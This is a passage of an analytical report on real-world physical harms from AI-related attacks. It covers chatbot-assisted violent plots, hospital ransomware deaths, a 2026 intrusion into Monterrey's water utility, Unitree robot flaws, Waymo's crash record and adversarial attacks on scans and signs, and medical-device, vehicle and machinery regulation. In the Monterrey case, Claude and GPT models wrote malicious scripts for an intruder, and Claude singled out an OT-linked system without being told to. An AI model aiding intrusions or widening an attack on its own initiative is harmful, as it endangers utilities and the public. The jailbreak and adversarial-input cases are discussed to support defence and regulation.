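All ten attackers would have chat logs in every row, and the logs might look much the same. Nobody knows the right ratio for violent plots. The laboratory trials can't supply it, because growing cells has little in common with planning a shooting. The formula also leaves out attacks that would have happened without a chatbot but hurt fewer people, and people who would never have started planning without one.

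As more people use chatbots, the number of plots involving them would rise even if chatbots made no difference to the plots. If 10 percent of adults use chatbots for everyday questions one year and 40 percent do so a few years later, the share of plotters with a chat log should also rise about fourfold. Police have long found maps and web searches on suspects' phones for the same reason: many people use them. Growing everyday use could explain part of the increase that Broekaert and Webber found in 2025.

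Some details of a case can still indicate whether a chatbot's help mattered. It probably did if the attacker had been stuck on a problem for weeks and solved it soon after a chatbot answered, or if the plan contained an unusual mistake that also appears in the chatbot's answer, but it probably mattered less if the attacker had already found the same information elsewhere. Ingram notes that many plots fail for reasons a chatbot can't fix, such as stress or lack of money. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to make attacks easier to plan without suddenly transforming terrorism, and to strengthen the tools that governments use against it.

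### Plots that leave no public record

Public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. If police arrest someone before an attack, they can search the person's phone, and prosecutors may describe the chats in court. But if a chatbot refuses to help and the person gives up, or if it gives bad advice and the plan fails unnoticed, the log may stay on a company's server without anyone reading it.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to help with an attack. Sixty lose interest, 25 give up because their plans don't work, police arrest ten, and five carry out an attack. A list compiled from police statements and news reports would include at most the 15 who were arrested or carried out an attack. If it included all 15, a third of the plots on the list would have ended in an attack, although only 5 percent of the people who asked for help attacked anyone. The list would also leave out everyone the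 chatbot discouraged.

Other gaps make the danger look smaller. An attacker who dies may leave a locked phone, and police may never learn about the chatbot account. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no log with any company. A chatbot can also expose a plot if the company's staff notice the messages and alert the police. Researchers would probably record this as an AI-assisted plot, even though the plotter would have been harder to catch without the chatbot.

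### Records that would allow a better estimate

| Record | Who has it | What it could help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Complete chat logs, with times, refusals and warnings | AI companies | Whether the person had already decided on violence, and how the chatbot responded |
| Searches, notes and purchases | Police | What the person knew before asking, and what they did with the answers |
| A comparison of the plan with the chatbot's advice | Forensic examiners | Whether the person followed the advice, including its mistakes |
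| Similar plots in which nobody used AI | Police and researchers | How often such plots succeed without a chatbot |
| Accounts suspended for violent content, and what their owners did next | AI companies and police | How many people ask for help and never attack anyone |

No single organisation holds all of this information. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies have classified reports, and researchers such as Juelich have interviews. She proposes a centre where government officials with security clearance and company representatives could combine what they know. This could help to check what former Boko Haram members have said, for example by looking for activity at the times and places they described. It would also give governments access to private conversations, most of them from people who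 will never hurt anyone, so the centre would need strict limits on what companies hand over.

A comparison between plots with and without AI would be weaker evidence than a controlled trial, because better-organised groups may be more likely both to use chatbots and to succeed. There are also few cases to compare. If 6 of 12 plots with a chatbot ended in an attack, compared with 3 of 12 similar plots without one, the success rate would be twice as high, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 0.65 to 6.2. Researchers would need many more cases, probably from several countries, to tell whether chatbots had made the plots more likely to succeed.

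## Incident records from hospitals, industry and roads

Ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, has hit enough hospitals for researchers to estimate the effect on patient deaths. They can't yet do the same for violent plots that involve chatbots. Ransomware doesn't need AI, so the hospital attacks give a baseline for how much physical harm a digital attack can do without it.

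### Deaths during ransomware attacks

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) studied ransomware attacks on US hospitals. They built a database of attacks and linked it to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. To measure how far patient numbers fell, they compared hospitals under attack with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. Hospitals that were never attacked would make a worse comparison, because they may have better computer systems and perhaps better care in general.

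According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient volume fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent. Later arrivals are harder to compare because ambulances may go elsewhere during an attack, so the people who still come in may be more or less ill than usual.

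SecureWorld (2024), describing an earlier version of the study, reports that about 3 in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die there, and about 4 in 100 do during an attack. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The formula $1 - 1/RR$, used earlier with an assumed ratio to find the share of successful plots that needed a chatbot, also applies here with a measured ratio. The death rate during an attack was 1.34 to 1.38 times the usual rate, so 25 to 28 percent of the deaths among Medicare patients in hospital during an attack would not have happened there without it, though nobody can tell which ones.

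The true total is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out people with other insurance and people whose ambulance had to travel further. However, if an attack delays discharges, this could inflate the estimate, because some patients who would have died at home may die in hospital instead.

Health officials have rarely linked a particular death to a cyberattack in public. On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which manages laboratories for National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in London. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that a long wait for a blood test result was a contributing factor. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death*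 (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. The trust didn't say that the patient would otherwise have lived.

Ransomware harms patients by withholding information, such as blood results. Staff know when a result is missing and can send the sample to another laboratory, although that takes time. An altered scan looks complete, so they have no reason to look for another. Altering scans might hurt fewer people than a ransomware attack that shuts down a whole hospital, but it would be much harder to notice.

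### AI-assisted attacks on industrial systems

Attackers have begun to use AI against operational technology, but in the best-documented case the intruder did not reach any machinery. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion in January 2026 at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to do much of the technical work. Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed more than 350 items from the intruder's own material, which researchers at another company, Gambit Security, had recovered. Most were malicious scripts written by AI. This evidence is unusually direct, because a victim's network normally shows what an attacker did but not whether they used AI to do it.

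The intruder seems to have had no plan to attack industrial equipment. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude recognised that one system was connected to the operational technology, which runs the equipment, and picked it out as a valuable target. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a bulletin for the water industry, notes that nobody had explicitly told the model to look for such a system. Attempts to log in to it failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the operational technology.

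Dragos concludes that the AI used publicly known methods and added nothing new for attacking industrial systems, but cut days or weeks of software development to hours. It also reports that real attackers aren't yet using AI to sabotage infrastructure autonomously. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and would benefit from greater alarm, which makes this conclusion more credible.

The case also shows why a count of incidents can mislead. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) records it in a database of AI incidents and hazards. The title omits that the attempt on the operational technology failed, and a count of entries would include this case even though, as far as anyone knows, no pump or valve moved.

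In August 2026, five US government agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that operate equipment such as pumps and valves. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), calls the threat "not a theoretical risk". The agencies believe the attackers were probably exploring systems and preparing for later disruption. They list consequences such as injuries to staff and damaged equipment as possibilities, not as events that had occurred.

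Other attacks that summer did affect physical processes. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that hackers changed the water pressure in some US towns, and that officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. *The Telegraph* also reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting the country's wider power supply. One security specialist had medium confidence that the same group was behind the US and British attacks.

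| Case | Evidence that the attackers used AI | Reported effect on a physical process |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility | Direct, from the intruder's own material | None |
| US industrial controllers | The assessment of five government agencies | None described |
| US water systems | Indirect, because an AI-generated script targeted a device that played a key role in the attacks | Changes in water pressure |
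| British power plant | Not known | Four-day shutdown |

The evidence of AI use is weaker for incidents that had physical effects than for those that didn't. AI may well have helped with the attacks on water systems, but the public record doesn't show that the attacks would have failed without it. The experts Sabin interviewed thought that AI mainly reduced the time and expertise attackers needed to exploit existing weaknesses. Utilities can therefore defend themselves largely with measures they should have taken anyway, such as keeping controllers off the public internet, though they may have less time to take them.

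None of these cases clearly meets the definition of physical harm. A change in water pressure could damage pipes or let in contamination, but precautionary advice doesn't mean anyone fell ill. The plant's operators may have shut it down to prevent damage.

### Security flaws in robots on sale

Researchers have found serious flaws in robots that customers already own. Two of the best-known disclosures concern Unitree, a Chinese company that sells four-legged and humanoid robots.

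Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that two security researchers found an apparent backdoor in the company's Go1 robot dogs, meaning a hidden way into the device rather than a trigger planted in a model's training data. It let outsiders spy on customers around the world. The flaw was listed as critical in a public catalogue of software flaws, with advice that owners disable the affected feature.

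In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw with greater potential for physical harm, affecting two four-legged and two humanoid models made by Unitree. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an attacker could take complete control of a robot, which could then take over other Unitree robots nearby without any action by their owners. The need to be within wireless range would limit the spread, but a warehouse or laboratory may keep many robots in one room.

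The researchers and Unitree described the repair differently. PC Gamer quotes the researchers as saying that Unitree had shown "no meaningful engagement" with their emails and had given them no timetable. Unitree later said that most fixes were complete and that updates would follow soon, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Expose UniPwn Flaws Letting Hackers Seize Unitree Robots and Spread Infections*. Both accounts could be true, because a company can repair a flaw without answering the people who reported it. A fix protects only the robots whose owners install it.

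Makris and Finisterre showed what an attacker could do, but did not find that anyone had done it. The flaw they described was in the software that connects the robot to a network rather than in its AI, so better refusals by a language model would not have helped.

Juraj Janosik, of the security company ESET, expects attackers to concentrate on such ordinary weaknesses. In Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, he argues that attackers rarely get in through the machine itself, and that stolen passwords, cloud services and update systems are easier routes that may give control of many machines at once. ESET sells protection for such systems, but the argument is plausible and fits the Monterrey case, where the intruder started in the office network. Janosik also recommends fixed safety limits that the AI can't override, though an attacker who controls the robot's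 computer may be able to change any limits that run on it.

### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Self-driving taxis have the best accident records of any AI-controlled machine that moves among the public. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US areas. The company publishes its own comparison with human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
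|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 1,023 injury crashes over that distance, but they were in about 182. These figures count every such crash, whoever was at fault.

The human rates come from police records for the places where Waymo operates. The company gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for time of day, and crashes are more common late at night. It also raises the human injury rate because, by a government estimate, 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

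The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, reached a similar result with its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covered 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. Per mile, the cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes a person would have reported, so another team might have counted somewhat differently.

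IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo's record therefore can't be generalized to all self-driving cars.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes the two incidents that led to the decision. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and on Highway 280 a car tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that the cars hit nothing. It then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After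 A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was the second halt in California that year.

Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars after some drove past signs that closed freeway ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In late November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police used hand signals, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

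The crash analysis describes what had already happened on other roads, so it is consistent with a ban based on what might happen next. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the company had offered the public freeway rides for only about a year. Injury counts also leave out cases where a car enters a closed lane and hits nobody, even if a road worker had to jump out of its way.

Three cars made the same mistake at one site, presumably because they share software. Shared software is also why a recall covers the whole fleet. Nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with the closure, but if genuine cones and signs can cause such mistakes across a fleet, deliberately misleading ones might too.

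#### Why crash rates say little about attacks

Good crash statistics can't show that a car resists attacks, because they depend on how often anyone attacks it. Let $M$ be the distance driven in millions of miles, $\lambda$ the number of attacks that cars meet per million miles, $s$ the attack success rate, and $h$ the chance that a successful attack injures someone. The expected number of extra injury crashes is

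$$E = M \lambda s h$$

Suppose Waymo's cars met one altered sign every 10 million miles, or about 27 over the whole distance, and one successful attack in ten caused an injury. Even if every altered sign fooled the cars, there would be only about 2.7 extra injury crashes. Chance alone typically moves a total of 182 injury crashes by about 13 in either direction, so nobody could tell from the crash rate whether the cars were completely vulnerable or completely resistant.

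The crash record still helps somewhat in estimating $h$, because a car that is good at avoiding pedestrians and crossing traffic may avoid a collision even after misreading a sign. But the crash record gives almost no information about $s$, which engineers have to measure by attacking the car themselves.

### Injuries from altered scans, signs or sensor data

None of the incidents above involved an injury that resulted from someone deliberately altering a scan, road sign or sensor reading to mislead an AI system. Researchers staged the altered scans and signs that fooled clinicians and commercial cars. Such injuries may still have happened, because Waymo and IIHS compared crash rates without checking for altered signs, and Neprash and colleagues studied only ransomware. A reliable answer would require searching medical, police and crash records specifically for such cases.

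Even if a thorough search found no attacks, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred, because an altered input is hard to recognise afterwards. When a radiologist misses a tumour, human error is enough to explain it, and few people would think to compare the stored image with the scanner's original. On a road, someone could remove an altered sign before investigators arrived, or police could mistake its stickers for vandalism. A self-driving taxi's recordings might preserve the evidence, so finding no attacks would be stronger evidence for taxis than for hospitals, if someone had checked the recordings for tampering.

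Reporting duties are also of limited use here because they usually begin with a known injury, crash or malfunction, so an alteration that nobody notices doesn't trigger them. A hospital or carmaker that only suspects tampering may prefer to keep quiet, since publicity could bring lawsuits and encourage imitators.

If each of $n$ real cases independently has a chance $d$ of becoming public, the chance that the public record contains none of them is $(1-d)^n$.

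| Chance that a single case comes to light | Chance of an empty record after 5 cases | Chance of an empty record after 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 61% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 3% | almost 0% |

An empty record would therefore be good evidence against a large number of obvious cases, but poor evidence against a few well-hidden ones.

Ransomware suggests that the chance of discovery could be very low. It is conspicuous because attackers lock the computers and demand money. Yet health officials did not publicly confirm that a cyberattack had contributed to a death until 2025, although Neprash and colleagues had estimated in the earlier version of their study that there were at least 42 deaths among Medicare patients alone by the end of 2021. An attacker who altered a scan would normally not announce it, unless they wanted a ransom.

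There may also have been very few attempts, since criminals have easier ways to make money or hurt someone. If that explains the lack of known cases, the lack is not evidence that the systems are secure, and attempts could increase if the attacks became easier or more profitable.

Random checks would work better for detecting altered scans than the method Neprash and colleagues used, which compared deaths before and after an attack. That method requires knowing when the attack began, and a secret alteration has no known starting date. Suppose a group of hospitals compared 3,000 randomly chosen scans with copies that the scanners had stored securely, and found no alterations. The true share of altered scans could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at the 95 percent confidence level. The check would rule out widespread tampering, but it would almost certainly miss an attacker who altered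 one patient's scan.

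## Rules for medical devices, vehicles and machines

Reporting duties may never apply to an altered scan or road sign that nobody notices, so what a company must show before selling a product matters a great deal. Regulators in the United States and the European Union (EU) now expect makers of medical devices and cars to provide evidence about cybersecurity, but their rules include few specific requirements about attacks on the AI model itself.

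### How product law differs from ordinary software practice

A company can usually release an app or a chatbot when it chooses and fix problems the same day, but product law requires the maker of a new heart monitor or car to show before the sale that it meets safety requirements. Depending on the country and the product, a regulator or an outside testing body approves it, or the maker certifies it. After the sale, the maker has to report certain injuries and malfunctions, and has to repair or take back a product that turns out to be dangerous. If the maker refuses, a regulator can often order a recall. Regulators can also restrict or withdraw permission to operate. In November 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways but not from city streets.

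Releasing a product first and patching it later is tolerable when a fault costs customers money that the company can refund, but it is a poor approach when a fault can cause irreversible injuries. But requiring a regulator to check every change would weaken security, because repairs would have to wait while attackers' methods kept improving. Rules for medical devices therefore try to let some repairs through quickly.

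### An imagined flaw in the US system

Suppose a company develops software that finds lung tumours on CT scans. To save time, it uses an image tokenizer that anyone can download, like those that Loughzali and colleagues attacked. Changes to a scan that are too faint for a radiologist to see make the software miss tumours.

#### Before the sale

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The company must also provide cybersecurity evidence if the device contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Congress enacted this requirement in December 2022 as section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (Morgan Lewis, *From Vulnerability to Violation*, 2025). The FDA interprets "connect" broadly, so even a USB port used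 only for servicing counts.

Section 524B requires this company to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and list the device's software components. The tokenizer should appear on that list if the company counts a downloaded model as a component. Hospitals with the list can then tell that they have the tokenizer when someone publishes an attack on it.

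The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, describes the evidence the agency would like to see. Most of it is advice, and it defines "should" as recommended, not required. One recommendation that fits the imagined flaw well is that manufacturers should assume an intruder controls the hospital's network and can alter the data on it, as Mirsky and colleagues did in a real hospital. A company that followed this advice might make its software reject any scan without a valid signature from the scanner. That would stop most outsiders, though not an insider who could get an altered image signed.

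The recommended tests are less likely to expose the flaw. One is fuzz testing, in which testers feed a program many random or malformed inputs to see whether it fails. But Loughzali and colleagues found that random changes did not harm models that a carefully designed change could defeat, so vulnerable software could pass. The FDA also recommends penetration testing, but the testers might break into the software's server without checking how the model responds to an altered scan. Test reports should state the testing's scope, duration and methods, and how independent the testers were, so an FDA reviewer could at least notice if nobody had attacked the model.

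The FDA can keep an insecure device off the market. Its guidance gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly identified threat. If the company couldn't provide adequate data, the FDA would probably decide that the software wasn't equivalent to the older product, and the company couldn't sell it through this procedure.

#### The unfinished guidance on AI devices

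In January 2025, the FDA published 67 pages of draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025), the guidance covers the whole life of a product. The guidance lists data poisoning and model evasion, another name for attacks with adversarial examples, among the threats that manufacturers should consider.

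The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software was still a draft on 2 May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*). The final version was on the agency's B-list for the year, meaning the FDA intended to publish it if resources permitted. Even the final version would contain only recommendations, so a manufacturer could omit adversarial testing without breaking a specific rule, although a reviewer could still ask for it.

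#### After the sale

Now suppose 200 hospitals have bought the software when university researchers discover the flaw and tell the company. As far as anyone knows, no patient has come to harm.

Section 524B requires the company to have a procedure for handling such reports and disclosing vulnerabilities. The company can fix most known vulnerabilities in its regular updates, but it must fix critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The FDA suggests that a connected thermometer may need less frequent updates than a surgical robot. The company is the first to judge whether the risk from a flaw is under control, and it has an incentive to argue that it is, on the grounds that an attacker would first have to get into the hospital's network. The FDA's advice to assume that the network is hostile weakens that argument.

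Under separate rules for injuries, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA once it learns that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is necessary to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths within 10 working days, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Missing a tumour on an altered scan might not count as a malfunction if the company had promised accuracy only on genuine scans.

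To repair the flaw, the company will probably have to retrain the model. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a way to do this without a new application for every change. The company submits a plan of the changes it expects to make, which the FDA reviews with the original application. The company can then make the changes covered by the plan. A plan that covered retraining against new attacks could get a repair to hospitals sooner, but it might not cover replacing the tokenizer.

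A company that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health normally has to tell the FDA within 10 working days, and the agency may classify a software update as a recall even if no hospital returns a device. Under guidance from 2016, the FDA generally doesn't enforce this reporting duty for a cybersecurity flaw that has caused no known serious injury or death, as long as the company warns its customers within 30 days, fixes the flaw within 60 and belongs to a group that shares information about threats. This policy encourages quick repairs, but it also leaves some flaws out of the public record of corrections.

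One part of the FDA's 2026 guidance suits most conventional software but fits AI poorly. The guidance lists "a change to an algorithm" that leaves the software's structure and connections the same as unlikely to affect cybersecurity. If a company needs a new application for such a change, it can submit less cybersecurity documentation. But Loughzali and colleagues compared two tokenizers with the same architecture and found one far easier to attack, so retraining might make a device easier to fool without changing anything else. The guidance describes only what is generally true, and a reviewer can ask for more documentation.

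### The same flaw in Europe

In the EU, the company would take its software to a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to assess products before sale. EU medical device law already sets information security requirements. Manufacturers currently have to report most serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died.

The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside assessment of that product. Article 15 of the Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names both data poisoning and adversarial examples (European Commission, *Article 15*). Companies must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate". The article does not specify when that is or how well the measures have to work, but it requires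 the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

#### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in late 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted an amended version of them in July. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

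| AI system | Main source of the AI duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety systems for water, power and other critical infrastructure | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an outside assessment | AI Act, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Robots and other machines | Machinery law, once the Commission has added AI requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | Vehicle law, in which the Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements into account | No single date |

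The amendment also exempts existing models. If the company sells the first unit of its imaging device in July 2028, it can keep selling that model for years without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. It would still have to obey medical device law. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of design changes. The exemption could discourage a company from replacing a weak component if the replacement would count as a significant change.

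The duties for medical devices may change again before they begin. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving these devices to the part of the AI Act where high-risk duties apply only if the Commission writes them into sector law, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The member states wanted to keep both sets of rules, and MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, reports that they prevailed in negotiations on the July amendment. But the European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal in a separate revision of medical device law, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The July amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where companies can skip AI Act duties because product law already gives equal protection. The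 duties the Commission can limit in this way include those in Article 15.

The EU has already made such a move for machines. Manufacturers won't have to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under machinery law. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, the protection moves to machinery law instead of disappearing. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes more cautiously that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, before the AI requirements arrive. It already requires safety controls to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause danger, where appropriate to the risk.

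### Cars and UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for vehicles in countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the EU. The EU has enforced it for new types of car since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer first needs a cybersecurity management certificate, which lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then has to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them and test the protections. An approval authority or its technical service checks a sample of this work. After the sale, the manufacturer has to monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year, and the authority can withdraw the certificate.

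The regulation lists many threats, including false messages to the car and tampering with what a sensor measures. It gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. It is less clear whether the regulation covers an altered stop sign, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and someone who puts stickers on a sign doesn't touch those components. A manufacturer might therefore leave altered signs out of its assessment, although it must also consider relevant risks that aren't on the list.

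The United States doesn't apply Regulation 155. Carmakers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which deals specifically with cybersecurity. The federal road safety agency issues voluntary cybersecurity guidance and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. This system is closer to ordinary software practice than US medical device law is, except that a carmaker can't choose to leave a dangerous defect unrepaired.

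### AI in power stations and water works

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia and several other countries published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology. It advises operators to understand the risks of AI before they adopt it, to test it away from live equipment, and to keep people responsible for decisions that affect safety. It also says operators should be able to continue without the AI if it fails. The agencies advise strongly against letting language models make safety decisions.

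This guidance is voluntary, and it concerns AI that the operator chooses to install. In the Monterrey intrusion, the attacker brought the AI, and the utility's best protection was an ordinary login that the attacker couldn't get past. Guidance on installing AI safely would have made little difference.

#### Risk assessments without likelihoods

The US government has also tried to identify the infrastructure most at risk from AI. An October 2023 executive order gave federal agencies 90 days to assess AI risks in the sectors they oversee, including attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems and design failures. In December 2024, GAO reported on the resulting 17 assessments, which covered 16 sectors and one subsector.

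| What the assessment should contain | Assessments that fully did this |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI in the sector | 17 of 17 |
| Ways to reduce the risks | 16 of 17 |
| Potential risks, including how likely they are | 0 of 17 |
| The level of each risk, from its likelihood and impact | 0 of 17 |

GAO found that only one assessment included any estimates of likelihood. The agencies had therefore listed protections without working out which dangers most needed them. Such a list would be little help to an operator who could afford only two of ten protections.

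This criticism conflicts less than it seems to with the FDA's view that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from past data or modelling, because GAO defines likelihood as the probability that a threat is capable of exploiting a vulnerability. That is close to the exploitability that the FDA asks manufacturers to assess. An agency can judge how hard it would be to attack a pump's software, and rank the risks accordingly, without knowing how many people will try.

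GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve its instructions to the agencies, and the department agreed. It had already issued a better template in August 2024, which still didn't fully cover likelihood, and it planned another update for that November. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and another order in March led to a pause in related work on infrastructure. In February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, and the department expected to carry it out by 31 March 2027, more than two years after agreeing to act quickly.

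### Whether the rules require adversarial testing

Several of these rules would lead a careful company to test its AI against attacks, but none specifies an attack that every product must withstand or a maximum attack success rate.

| Rule | Legally binding | What it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes | Reasonable assurance that the device is secure |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | No | Penetration tests and tests with unexpected inputs |
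| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from the dates above | Measures against adversarial examples and data poisoning, where appropriate |
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, in countries that apply it | Tests that the car's security measures work |
| CISA's joint guidance | No | Testing before use on live equipment |

The World Economic Forum article that described a car with inverted controls also calls on regulators to make resistance to adversarial attacks a basic requirement. Laboratory evidence supports this aim, since software that was highly accurate on ordinary images could fail on nearly every altered one. But a single pass mark would be hard to set because results depend so much on the test. Published attacks on traffic signs worked far less often against cars sold to the public, and RoboGuard did much worse in an outside benchmark than in its designers' own tests.

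A fixed test would also encourage companies to prepare only for that test. Chatbot companies seem to have done something similar when their products began to block the techniques the BBC had used but remained vulnerable to others. It would be better to require independent testers who know how the product's defences work to design their own attacks and report how often they succeed. The FDA could get much closer to this by stating that a penetration test of an AI device should include attacks on the model. It already recommends that test reports describe the testers' independence and methods.

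### When a machine contains someone else's model

A robot company may rent a general-purpose language model to plan its robot's movements. If a jailbreak makes the robot hit someone, the robot company, the model's developer and the robot's owner may blame one another.

US medical device rules put most of the responsibility on the manufacturer. According to the FDA, the manufacturer has to assess the security of all the software in its device, including software from other companies, and make sure that suppliers meet its requirements. A small device maker may struggle to do this when the supplier is a large AI company, which can change or retire a model on its own schedule and may not reveal how it trained the model.

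Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company generally takes on the legal duties for an AI system if it sells a high-risk product containing that system under its own name, or if it turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. Suppliers must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the company needs, and the July amendment added fines for those that don't cooperate.

But Article 25 won't apply directly to robots, because the same amendment moved machines out of the high-risk regime. The European Union lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over into machinery law, and Article 25 isn't among them. Unless the Commission adds something similar, a robot maker will have to get this cooperation by contract. The developer will still have to meet the AI Act's separate duties on general-purpose models.

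A planner that can drive a household robot into someone should count as a safety component, however the company describes it, because the legal definition covers any component whose failure endangers people, as well as those with a safety function. The company might also dispute this by describing the planner as software meant only for convenience or user assistance, which has no safety function under the amendment.

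An injured person may find it easier to claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and allows claims against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole machine. Courts can also consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. The victim would still have to prove the defect, which may be difficult if nobody recorded the input that misled the robot.

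### More than 30 standards

The World Economic Forum counts over 30 safety and cybersecurity standards that apply to AI in machines. Most of them predate such AI and assume predictable software. The Forum argues that companies face overlapping requirements, such as those in the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation, with no common technical map.

The count overstates the burden on most companies because it adds up standards for cars, factories and medical devices, and the maker of a tumour detector doesn't need to follow the car standards. The July amendment also deals with much of the overlap in the Forum's example. A more serious problem is that some risks may not be covered by any standard. A hospital delivery robot that uses a rented language model might satisfy a machinery standard and a network security standard, although neither required anyone to test whether a sign on the wall could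 redirect it.

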